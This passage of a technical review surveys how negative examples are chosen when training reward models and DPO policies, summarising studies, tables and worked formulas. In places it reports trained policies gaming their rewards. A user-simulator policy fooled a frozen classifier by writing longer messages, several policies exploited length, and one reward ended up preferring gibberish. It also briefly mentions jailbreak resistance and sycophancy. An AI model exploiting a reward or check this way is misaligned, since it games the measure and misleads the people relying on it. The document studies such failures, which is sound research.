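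Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They trained a model to play the user in conversations with an assistant, using real users' messages as the demonstrations. Part of the reward came from a classifier that separated real users from simulated ones. They counted a conversation as natural if at least one of three detectors rated it as probably human.

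| Training | Conversations rated natural |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 68.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without the classifier | 42.0% |
| With a frozen classifier | 11.3% |
| With a classifier retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Using a frozen classifier gave worse results than using none. In early runs, the policy learned within 75 steps to fool a frozen classifier by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The classifier was probably easier to fool because it had only 395 million parameters, while the policy had eight billion. Retraining the classifier prevented the damage but hardly improved on supervised fine-tuning. The strictest detector, which Gul and colleagues trained separately for each simulator, rated the final model as less human than the fine-tuned one.

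In all these failures the policy exploited length, as it did against the frozen reward of Wiliński and colleagues. Refitting that reward on recent answers kept the average answer at 648 tokens instead of 1,480 and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. When the reward did not include length as a feature, refitting made little difference (84.6% against 83.7%). Fresh negatives seem to matter most when the reward includes a feature that the policy can easily exaggerate.

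Fixed negatives can also work well if the policy never searches for answers that the reward overrates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, sampled the base model's answers once, paired them with GPT-5-Chat's, and trained the policy with DPO after brief supervised fine-tuning. The result matched or beat the method of Ye and colleagues in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set, and training was ten times faster. This evidence is indirect, and DPO differs from reinforcement learning in more than its negatives, but it shows that a good policy does not always require negatives that are updated as it improves. Chen and colleagues expect the old answers to be most useful early in training, while the policy still resembles the base model.

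### Keeping some older negatives

If the negatives come only from the policy's newest answers, the reward can stop penalizing older mistakes. If the policy stops making a certain mistake for a while, the mistake disappears from the negatives, and training no longer keeps its score low. The policy may then start making it again.

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that replaces half of each batch of reward-training pairs in Ye and colleagues' method with pairs from earlier steps. The policy's average score rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points, on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. The gain appeared with two policy models and three judges. In one run of 748 updates, the reward's accuracy on the policy's current answers fell below chance six times with only new negatives and once with the mixture.

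In the log-ratio formula, the generator is now a blend of the current policy and its recent versions. Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer, A and B. The expert gives A 80% of the time, the current policy 20% and recent versions 50%. With negatives from the current policy only, the reward for A is 2.77 higher than for B. With an equal blend, the generator gives A 35% of the time and the difference is 2.01. A still gets the higher reward, but the rewards change less when the policy swings temporarily.

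The pool covered only about the last 16 steps, so the older pairs were not much older than the new ones. The benefit probably came from steadier training, not from easier negatives. Damani and colleagues also mixed recent and older outputs to reduce forgetting, and they left out any that failed their automatic tests so that the classifier would not train on obvious errors. Zeng and colleagues used only the new policy's answers in round 2. Keeping some from round 1 might have prevented the small loss on Chat, but they did not try it.

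## Very easy negatives: an older model's answers and unrelated web text

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the negatives got harder as the policy improved, but other researchers have tried negatives that are very easy to tell from the positives. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (Xu, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) used answers from an older model, which differ from the positives in both quality and style. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used passages of web text that come from the same kind of source as the positives but don't fit the prompt. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of easy negatives from the effect of cues about the source.

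### An older model's answers

Xu and colleagues used Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. They added answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which gave three possible pairings of models. They always treated the stronger model's answer as the positive, without judging individual answers. They took the ranking of the models from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares two models' answers to 805 instructions.

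They trained LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, on each pairing, using DPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). Both methods train the policy directly on pairs, so these results are indirect evidence about rewards. The models are also long out of date. The table shows how often the positive's source beat the negative's source on AlpacaEval, and how often each trained policy beat a LLaMA-7B trained only to imitate ChatGPT.

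| Positive | Negative | Positive's source wins | DPO policy wins | SLiC policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | InstructGPT | 95.3% | 59.6% | 22.9% |
| ChatGPT | InstructGPT | 89.4% | 48.6% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 83.5% | 56.0% | 41.3% |

DPO gave the best policy when it was trained on the pairs with the widest gap, GPT-4 against InstructGPT. Xu and colleagues suggest that these pairs had the least noise. If the AlpacaEval figures carry over to the training prompts, about one in 20 InstructGPT answers was a false negative when paired with GPT-4, compared with about one in six ChatGPT answers.

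The width of the gap does not explain the whole pattern, though, because the pairing with the narrowest gap did better than the middle one. The two pairings with GPT-4 positives differ only in their negatives, and the win rate was 3.6 points higher with the easier negatives. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so that difference could be chance. With InstructGPT's answers as negatives, the win rate was 11 points higher when the positives came from GPT-4 instead of ChatGPT. The choice of positives therefore mattered more than the choice of negatives, as it did for Sun and van der Schaar. On a second set of 218 prompts, the two pairings with GPT-4 positives had the same win rate, 68.1%.

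None of these DPO policies did as well as imitation of GPT-4, which won 61.2% after one pass over the data. The easy negatives were more useful later in training. A model that had imitated ChatGPT and then made three passes over GPT-4's answers won 72.8%, and one pass of DPO on GPT-4 and InstructGPT pairs raised this to 77.3%. Xu and colleagues report that imitation had converged by then, but they show no run with a fourth pass. They also did not try harder pairs alone at this stage, though in other runs they changed the mix of easy and hard pairs during training.

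### Why SLiC reversed the order

With SLiC, the widest gap gave the worst policy. The loss for one pair is

loss = max(0, δ − log P(positive) + log P(negative)) − λ · log P(reference answer),

where P is the probability that the policy gives an answer to the prompt. The first term is zero once the log probability of the positive exceeds that of the negative by δ. The second term keeps the policy close to a fine-tuned model, which supplies the reference answer. Xu and colleagues set δ and λ to 1, so every pair had to reach the same margin, however different its two answers were.

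DPO instead measures how far the policy has moved from its reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the positive a log probability of −150 and the negative −60. This can easily happen when the positive is longer, because each extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer. SLiC's first term starts at 91, and its gradient keeps the same weight until the policy has made up the entire difference. DPO subtracts the initial difference, so its margin starts at 0. With β = 0.1, as Xu and colleagues used, the margin reaches 3 once the policy has shifted the difference by 30 in the positive's favor. By then the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05.

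Xu and colleagues suggest that SLiC may have done worse than DPO on every pairing because of its fixed margin. They do not explain why it did worst on the widest gap. Perhaps GPT-4's answers differed most from InstructGPT's in length and wording, which would put their raw probabilities furthest apart and make the fixed margin hardest to reach. This is a guess, and they report no runs with other values of δ. In any case, the reversal is probably due more to the loss than to the negatives. The pairwise loss for explicit reward models has no fixed margin, so the SLiC result is a poor reason to avoid easy negatives when training those models.

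### A reward model that preferred gibberish

Xu and colleagues also tested this directly by training explicit reward models on the same pairs. They then trained a policy against the reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tried three strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and even the best policy won 0% of its comparisons against either the imitator of ChatGPT or the imitator of GPT-4.

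In one example, the prompt asked for a vegan version of a fried rice recipe. The reward trained on GPT-4 and InstructGPT pairs gave a score of 34.6 to the policy's string of broken words and stray punctuation, and 22.2 to a coherent recipe from a fine-tuned model. Interpreted as log-odds, that difference means odds of about 250,000 to 1 that the gibberish was the GPT-4 answer.

Xu and colleagues think the reward model probably overfitted to differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The collapse may also have happened because neither model writes gibberish, so the training pairs did not determine how gibberish should score. Negatives from ChatGPT would have had the same problem, so the collapse is weak evidence against easy negatives in particular. Negatives from the policy's current answers would have included the gibberish and lowered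 its score.

The reinforcement learning was also fragile. Xu and colleagues repeated it with two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The policies now wrote coherent text, but each won only 36.1% of comparisons with the model trained to imitate ChatGPT, so some of the failure must come from the training setup. Xu and colleagues don't report their own reward's accuracy on held-out pairs or any best-of-N results, so that reward may still have ranked ordinary answers reasonably well.

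### Web text as both positive and negative

Fan and colleagues did without a generator. They joined mathematical web pages into one long stream and cut it into passages of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each passage served as the prompt and the remaining 1,024 as the positive. The negatives for that prompt were the continuations of all the other passages in the same training batch, which are known as in-batch negatives. For a batch of B passages with openings p and continuations r, the loss is

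loss = average over all i and all j ≠ i of −log σ(s(p_i, r_i) − s(p_i, r_j)),

where s is the reward model's score. This is the usual pairwise loss, and a batch of 32 passages provides 32 × 31 = 992 pairs. Fan and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of every score to keep the scores close to zero. They trained on only 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 passages.

The experiment trains an explicit reward model, but its positives are ordinary web pages rather than an expert's answers to questions. It is therefore direct evidence about easy negatives but only a loose analogy for demonstrations. A developer who has demonstrations would come closest to this setup by using the expert's answer to a different prompt as the negative.

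### What unrelated negatives can teach

In this method, the collection of web pages as a whole plays the part of the generator. The ideal reward is

r(opening, continuation) = log[p(continuation | opening)/p(continuation)] + c(opening),

which measures how much more likely a continuation becomes once the opening is known. The positives and negatives come from the same pages, so source cues cancel out, and the pairs are easy because their subjects differ.

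Quality can also cancel out of the reward. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, shows this with a simple model. If the same share of texts is correct on every topic, correct texts are as common among the negatives as among the positives, and the ideal reward gives a correct and an incorrect text on the same topic equal scores.

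The argument is less damaging when correctness depends on the prompt. Suppose each page poses a sum with a single-digit result, and all ten digits are equally common as results. The right digit appears on 90% of the pages, and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine digits. For any one sum, the right digit appears in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, so its ideal reward is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. Each wrong digit appears in 1.1% of positives and 10% of negatives, so its ideal reward is −2.2. The right answer therefore scores 4.4 higher than a wrong one. But the ideal reward is no higher for avoiding a mistake that is equally common whatever the prompt, such as a misspelled word.

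A real reward model may never learn to check the sum, because it can separate most pairs by recognizing the subject. Once a pair is well separated, it has little further effect on training.

Fan and colleagues found some evidence that how well a continuation fits its prompt overlaps with what people value. They scored a sample of their web data with one of the Skywork reward models, a strong family trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. The true continuations scored about 4 points higher on average than the mismatched ones.

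### Results with web text

Fan and colleagues tested their rewards on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the benchmark that Zeng and colleagues used. Before training, a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a random output layer averaged about 26 across five random seeds. The table shows the model's largest gain, in points, at any time during training.

| Training setup | Mathematics | Safety | Other | Whole benchmark |
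|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 8 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Batches of 16 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Batches of 32 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Passages divided only between sentences | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

Using the peak score makes the gains look somewhat better than a stopping point chosen in advance would. The final scores are also low. The best of these Llama rewards reached 36.2, while the Skywork reward built on a Llama model of the same size scores 74.7. A reward that started from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen chat model scored 57.0.

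The last row of the table is the closest thing to an ablation on the negatives. In that run, Fan and colleagues split openings from continuations only between sentences, while the other runs also allowed splits mid-sentence. Nearly all of the overall gain disappeared, which they attribute to easier negatives. The restriction meant discarding many passages, so the ones left in a batch came from scattered pages. Without it, many passages in a batch were neighbors from the same page, so their continuations shared a subject and were harder to reject.

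If they are right, most of the effect came from the related negatives, and the experiment is weak evidence for using wholly unrelated ones. But the comparison is confounded, because the sentence rule also changed which text remained and how long the openings were. And when a passage breaks mid-sentence, the true continuation has to complete the sentence, which adds a grammatical clue unrelated to the difficulty of the negatives. Fan and colleagues did not vary the share of negatives from the same page while keeping everything else fixed.

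The benefit of larger batches has a similar explanation. A prompt with 31 negatives is more likely to have a difficult one among them than a prompt with seven. But it also has more than four times as many comparisons, so the effect of difficulty is hard to separate from the effect of quantity.

### Selecting answers and training policies

Best-of-N selection with the reward built on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model generally picked better answers as the number of candidates rose to 32, especially when the candidates came from a larger model. This was true on two mathematics benchmarks and two tests of safety and instruction following. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a reward trained without the penalty on large scores did best with a few candidates and did worse than random choice with many. Fan and colleagues suspect that noisy pairs led this reward to give extreme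 scores to a few answers, which were then selected.

They also used the Qwen-based reward to train two Llama chat models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. As a control, they repeated the training with rewards from the same Qwen model before it had seen any web text, when its output layer was still random. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set.

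| Reward | Llama 3B, MATH | Llama 3B, GSM8K | Llama 8B, MATH | Llama 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained reward | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Web-text reward | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |

Across the four columns, the reward trained on web text gained only 0.7 to 2.1 points more than the untrained reward, which has a random output layer. In the first column, the web-text reward improved on the starting model by 15.2 points, and the untrained reward improved on it by 13.1. These figures come from the best of five epochs, so they would not show a later decline caused by reward hacking.

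Web text may be more useful as preparation for other training. Fan and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter Llama base model on a mixture of curated preferences, which raised its RewardBench 2 score by 6.5 points. The gain was 10.4 points when they started from the web-text reward and 13.1 when they started from the chat version of the same Llama model. Learning which responses fit a prompt seems to help later training, though a chat model has already learned most of this.

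### Content and source separated in image captions

Li and colleagues tested the difference between easy content and easy sources more directly, with explicit rewards for image captions. The positives were captions written by people. The negatives were captions of other images, model-written captions of the same image, or the original captions with errors added. The table shows each reward's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, which compares pairs of answers about images. All the rewards used the same two-billion-parameter model, but Li and colleagues trained the whole model in some runs and only a small output layer in others, so only rows with the same entry in the third column are comparable.

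| Negative | Main difference from the positive | What they trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | Nothing | 56.3% |
| Caption of another image | Content | Whole model | 55.9% |
| Same caption with mixed errors | Details or order | Whole model | 58.2% |
| Model's caption of the same image | Author | Output layer | 36.0% |
| Same caption with one word changed | One fact | Output layer | 67.3% |

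With captions of other images as negatives, the reward reached 99% accuracy on pairs of that kind but did no better than the untrained model on the benchmark. This supports the prediction that a reward trained on unrelated negatives from the same source learns about topics but little about quality.

The reward trained on human and model captions of the same image did much worse than chance on the benchmark. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to tell a human author from a model. Both answers in each benchmark pair come from models, so this cue could not help, and the reward happened to favor the wrong answers. In best-of-N selection from 16 captions, it also chose captions that mentioned absent objects more often than random choice did, in all four combinations of model and test set. In one combination, 42.2% of the captions it chose had this error, compared with 37.0% for random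 choice.

Negatives from a different source therefore did much more damage than negatives with different content, even though the captions of other images were easier to reject. This fits what Xu and colleagues suspected about their own reward, whose positives and negatives also came from different authors.

However, using a single source did not remove every stray cue. On a benchmark category that is sensitive to answer length, the reward trained on captions of other images scored 22.4%, compared with 45.1% for the one trained on captions with mixed errors. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to a shortcut based on length and style. They note that the loss does not force a reward to ignore length, even when most pairs match in length, because each batch also compares captions of different images.

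## Larger and smaller models paired: how wide the quality gap should be

Negatives from a different kind of writer contain source cues, as the image caption experiment showed. Pairing a larger and a smaller model from the same family may reduce this problem, since such models tend to share many habits while the larger one usually answers better. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) trained an explicit reward model on such pairs. Their results are direct evidence about rewards, although the positives came from ordinary models, not experts. The later experiments in this section are indirect evidence because they train policies with DPO, but they vary the quality gap much more systematically.

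### Ranking answers by size and prompt

Kim and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA models, which had no chat training, and put a few sample conversations before each question to show the models how an assistant answers. Earlier research had found that people tend to prefer answers from larger models and from longer prompts, so the team used those findings to rank five set-ups before seeing any answers.

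| Rank | Model size | Sample conversations in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 billion parameters | Three, written to be fuller and more faithful |
| 2 | 30 billion | Five ordinary ones |
| 3 | 13 billion | Three ordinary ones |
| 4 | 7 billion | Three ordinary ones |
| 5 | 7 billion | One ordinary one |

All five set-ups answered 10,000 generated queries. In each pair of answers, the one from the higher-ranked set-up became the positive example. The lower-ranked set-up often gave the better answer, however, and the resulting labelling errors made reward training unstable, so Kim and colleagues added two filters.

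The first filter removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know". It also kept a pair only if the positive was longer than the negative or longer than M − S/2, where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of all the answers to that query. Very short answers from these models were often failed generations, and this rule removed them without requiring every positive to be the longer answer. The second filter was another reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Only pairs in which this model also scored the positive higher were kept, which left about 13,700.

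The table shows how well rewards trained on different data agreed with human preferences on the Helpful part of HH-RLHF.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always choose the longer answer) | 59.4% |
| StackExchange pairs only | 63.7% |
| Ranked pairs with both filters | 65.2% |
| Ranked pairs without the StackExchange filter | 63.3% |
| Ranked pairs without the first filter | 55.5% |
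| 11,738 human-labeled pairs | 65.2% |
| 43,835 human-labeled pairs | 71.8% |

The filtered pairs were as useful as a similar number of human labels, but partly because of the filters. The StackExchange data alone came within 1.5 points of the full method, and without the first filter the reward did worse than always choosing the longer answer.

The reward was also useful for selecting answers. Kim and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate whichever of four answers the reward scored highest. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model won 54.3% of comparisons with Alpaca, an early chat model, while a model trained on unselected answers won 40.0%. Reinforcement learning with the same reward improved the model further, whereas the reward that Xu and colleagues trained on pairs of GPT-4 and InstructGPT answers had led to gibberish.

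The prompt contributed more to the quality gap than model size did. In 160 judgments against Alpaca, the seven-billion-parameter model won 12 with three ordinary sample conversations in its prompt, and the 30-billion-parameter model won 39 with five. With the better prompt, the smaller model won 52. That prompt also encouraged longer answers, so its answers differed from the others in style as well as quality.

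Using five set-ups may have limited the harm from such cues. A habit peculiar to the 13-billion-parameter model, for example, would appear in the preferred response when that model was paired with either of the two set-ups ranked below it, and in the rejected response when it was paired with either of the two above. Only cues that grow or shrink steadily along the ranking, as length may do, would keep their full influence. Kim and colleagues did not test this or compare wide gaps with narrow ones.

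### Learning from two weak models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a policy can learn from the quality gap, or delta, between two answers even when both are weak. If the positive is no better than what the policy can already write, imitating it would not help and might do harm. But under their hypothesis, training the policy to prefer that positive over a worse answer makes the policy better than the positive.

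The formula for DPO's best policy shows how this could happen. Suppose that the policy is right 70% of the time, the source of the positives 60% and the source of the negatives 45%. Being correct is then worth

log(0.60/0.40) − log(0.45/0.55) = 0.61

units of reward. With β equal to 1, DPO adds this to the policy's own log-odds of being right, which are 0.85. The total of 1.45 corresponds to an accuracy of 81%, higher than either source and higher than the policy before training. Swapping the positives and negatives would lower accuracy to 56%, and using two equally good sources would leave it at 70%. The same reasoning applies to an explicit reward. If a reward learns that correctness is worth 0.61, it can rank a strong model's answers properly even though the answers it was trained on were weaker.

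Geng and colleagues first tested these predictions with a toy measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, which wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Positive | Negative | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
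| DPO with the pair reversed | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO with equal answers | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Imitation lowered the policy's number of headings toward three, while DPO on pairs that differed by one heading raised it far beyond anything in the data. The results with reversed and equal pairs rule out that DPO raises the number of headings whatever the data. The result is also a warning, because the pairs favored more headings without setting a limit, and the trained policy turned almost every word into a heading.

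The second test used real answers. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the positives for 50,000 prompts, so they were no better than what it could already produce. A three-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the negatives. The policy's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3 with DPO, but fell to 62.7 when it was trained to imitate its own answers and to 63.2 when the positives and negatives were swapped. These differences are small, but they are in the directions the hypothesis predicts.

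### Matching a recipe that used GPT-4o

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open eight-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Its developers had improved it with DPO on answers from a pool that included models with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o scored those answers, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of two small models from the same family, always using the larger one's answer as the positive. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

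| Preference data | Average of the positives' source | Average of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Mixed | 63.0 |

The best small pair did as well as the original data, even though GPT-4o rated its positives at 3.98 out of 5 on average and the original ones at 4.44. Its lead of 0.4 points is too small to matter, particularly as Geng and colleagues chose the best of five random seeds for this run, as the Tülu 3 developers did. Over a third of the improvement over the starting model came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which the policy's score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Its score on MATH also rose, from 31.2 to 42.6.

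The recipe also raised the average of a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data. It also worked with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, though the gain on Tülu was a point smaller than with DPO.

Model size roughly predicted which response in a pair was better. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, so by its judgment about one negative in five was a false negative. Relabeling the pairs with GPT-4o's preferences did not help, and gave an average of 62.9. A fairly high rate of false negatives therefore seems tolerable when the positives are better than the negatives on average.

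Using models from one family still left some cues to which model wrote an answer, such as length. In the best small dataset, positives averaged 709 tokens and negatives 777. With the 1.5B and 0.5B models, positives averaged 777 and negatives 1,317. Geng and colleagues suggest that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. A reward trained on these pairs could learn to penalize long or repetitive answers as well as wrong ones. That is useful, but it would make the wider gap look more informative about correctness than it is.

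### Twenty-one pairs of models

Geng and colleagues tested how wide the gap should be using seven Qwen 2.5 chat models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the quality gap was the difference between each pair's average scores. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on each dataset.

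Benchmark scores rose with the quality gap up to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data, which was made quite differently, fit the same curve. One dataset, with Qwen 1.5B responses as positives and Qwen 0.5B responses as negatives, did worse than its gap predicted. Qwen 1.5B was much weaker than the policy.

Geng and colleagues examined the positives separately by taking the best result for each model that supplied them. Positives from a 3B model worked better than those from a 1.5B model, but once the positives were about as good as the policy's own answers, stronger ones added little. By contrast, imitation helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and it kept improving with that model's strength. Even imitating the 72B model gave a smaller gain than DPO with 3B positives.

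The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the gap from the effect of each source's strength. The widest gaps come from pairing a very strong model with a very weak one, and a narrow gap at the top of the range means that the negatives are strong too. The results also do not explain why real gains plateau. In the worked example, replacing the negatives with answers that are right only 20% of the time should raise the policy's accuracy from 81% to 93%. There are two possible explanations for the plateau, neither of which Geng and colleagues tested. Training may separate very easy pairs quickly, after which their gradient weight is small, or very weak answers may differ from the positives in ways unrelated to the policy's own mistakes.

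Two datasets made the policy worse than it was before training. Both used the 72B model's answers as positives, with the 32B model's answers as negatives in one and the 14B model's in the other. As it trained on these pairs, the policy became less likely to write the positives as well as the negatives. DPO can do this because its loss depends only on the margin, which widens if both probabilities fall but the negative's falls faster. Geng and colleagues conjecture that the effect is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, since the policy then learns to avoid good answers.

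The conjecture is plausible but incomplete, because the 32B and 14B models are also a strong pair with a narrow gap, and training on their answers did not push the policy below its starting score. The problem may also be less serious for explicit reward models. A reward model can score a good answer slightly below an excellent one and still far above a bad one, and the slightly lower score does not by itself make any policy less likely to write the good answer. The failure is therefore better evidence about DPO than about training a reward model with near-expert negatives.

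The larger model in a pair can also be better on average but worse on some measures. Training on Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B answers lowered the policy's average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues note that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, with average scores of 57.6 and 71.1, so on this measure the pairs favored the weaker model's answers. This can't fully explain the drop, because training on Llama 3B over Llama 1B answers also lowered the policy's score, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B. The original Tülu 3 data had a similar effect, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the prompts all these datasets share.

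### Why the gap between weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Here a model is a vector θ, which answers a yes-or-no question about an input x according to the sign of the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩. Each input is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and an ideal vector θ* always gives the right answer. A model's accuracy then depends only on its angle to θ*. If α is the cosine of that angle,

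accuracy = 1 − arccos(α)/π.

The student, which plays the part of the policy, has cosine α_0. Two teachers supply the positive and negative answers, and their cosines are α_c and α_r, with α_c larger than α_r. Training raises the log probability of the better teacher's answer and lowers that of the weaker teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel. When they disagree, the student moves toward the better teacher's answer. Scaling both teachers to length 1 and averaging over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

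v = θ_c − θ_r.

The part of v that points along θ* has length α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are much worse than the student. The rest of v, at right angles to θ*, reflects the teachers' errors. The student, also scaled to length 1, has an error component of its own. A small step along v brings the student closer to θ* if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · ⟨error part of the student, error part of v⟩.

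The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The right side is noise, which is large when the better teacher shares the student's errors and the weaker teacher does not. Errors that both teachers make equally cancel, as features common to both sources do in the log-ratio formula.

If the teachers' errors point in random directions, they will rarely line up with the student's when d is large, because random directions are then almost at right angles to one another. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student is right 80% of the time and the two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. With d above 2,000, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student. By their formula, the exact threshold for this example is about 1,600 dimensions, and narrowing the gap so that the weaker teacher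 is right 65% of the time raises it to about 6,500.

The theorem shows that weak positives can be useful, but it is a poor guide to how wide the gap should be. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it predicts a wider gap always helps, whereas the gains for language models leveled off. Its loss also lacks the sigmoid, so an easy pair keeps its full influence throughout training, and the student has to stop before the teachers' errors accumulate. The least realistic assumption is probably that errors are random. Language models learn from much of the same text and may well share mistakes. The policy would learn a mistake more strongly if the larger model made it and the smaller one did not.

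### Wide gaps in Olmo 3

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, applied delta learning to open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models with DPO on pairs chosen for their contrast, then with reinforcement learning on tasks that included mathematics and code. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B wrote the positives and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the negatives. It also found that pairs like these can make a model more likely to agree with users.

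Ettinger and colleagues also tried stronger generators throughout, which made the negatives stronger too, but this failed. That is consistent with the result when Geng and colleagues paired the 72B model with the 32B model. For the Olmo 3 models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of the answers in the preference data to encourage brevity. Without a correction like this, a policy can learn to be wordy simply because the larger model is.

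Reinforcement learning improved the reasoning models more when it followed DPO than when it came straight after supervised fine-tuning. So wide-gap pairs can be part of a successful recipe for a large model, but the final scores reflect several stages of training and don't isolate the effect of the gap. Curci and colleagues, however, got little or no benefit from the same pair of Qwen3 models when they trained a smaller policy.

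### The case for better positives

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the positives, using the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT starting model. They scored answers from many sources with a strong public reward model and kept five for each prompt, labeled best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained the policy with DPO on different combinations of these answers. The table shows the results with 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, averaged over five benchmarks. The starting model's average was 54.5.

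| Positive | Negative | Gap in reward score | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 64.3 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 62.8 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 62.8 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 62.0 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 62.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 60.2 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 59.8 |

Changing the positive answer from low to best raised the average by 4.5 points, while changing the negative answer from high to worst raised it by 2.3. The width of the gap cannot explain this, because pairs of best and high answers did better than pairs of low and worst answers despite a narrower gap. On a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant, the choice of negative changed the average by 0.5 points and the choice of positive changed it by about 3.

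Pan and colleagues also kept the same positives and changed only the negatives. On AlpacaEval 2, widening the quality gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In a second comparison, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Better positives raised the win rate by 7.1 and 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the positives hardly matter once they reach the policy's own level. The low and medium positives may have been below that level, where Geng and colleagues also found that better positives help, but we can't tell because Pan and colleagues don't report scores for the policy's own answers. The two studies also use different measures. Pan and colleagues rely heavily on AlpacaEval 2, which judges chat answers as a whole, while Geng and colleagues use it as one of 11 benchmarks.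 A judge of chat answers may give high scores for much the same qualities as the reward model that chose the best positives.

The two papers agree more closely about the negatives. Both found that weak positives can still improve the policy. On UltraFeedback, pairs of low and worst answers gave over half of the largest gain. Both also found that widening an already clear quality gap adds little. This second result matters more to a developer whose demonstrations are fixed, since they can choose only the negatives.

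Pan and colleagues' theoretical argument for the importance of positives does not carry over to explicit rewards. They consider DPO with fixed positives and negatives continually sampled from the current policy. When β is small, every pair has a gradient weight close to 0.5. The push away from the negatives then averages to nearly zero, because raising the probability of some answers lowers that of others, and these changes cancel when averaged over the policy's own samples. This leaves the push toward the positives and a small pull toward the reference model, so DPO becomes almost the same as imitation. In their test on UltraFeedback, the two methods performed similarly, with win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for imitation.

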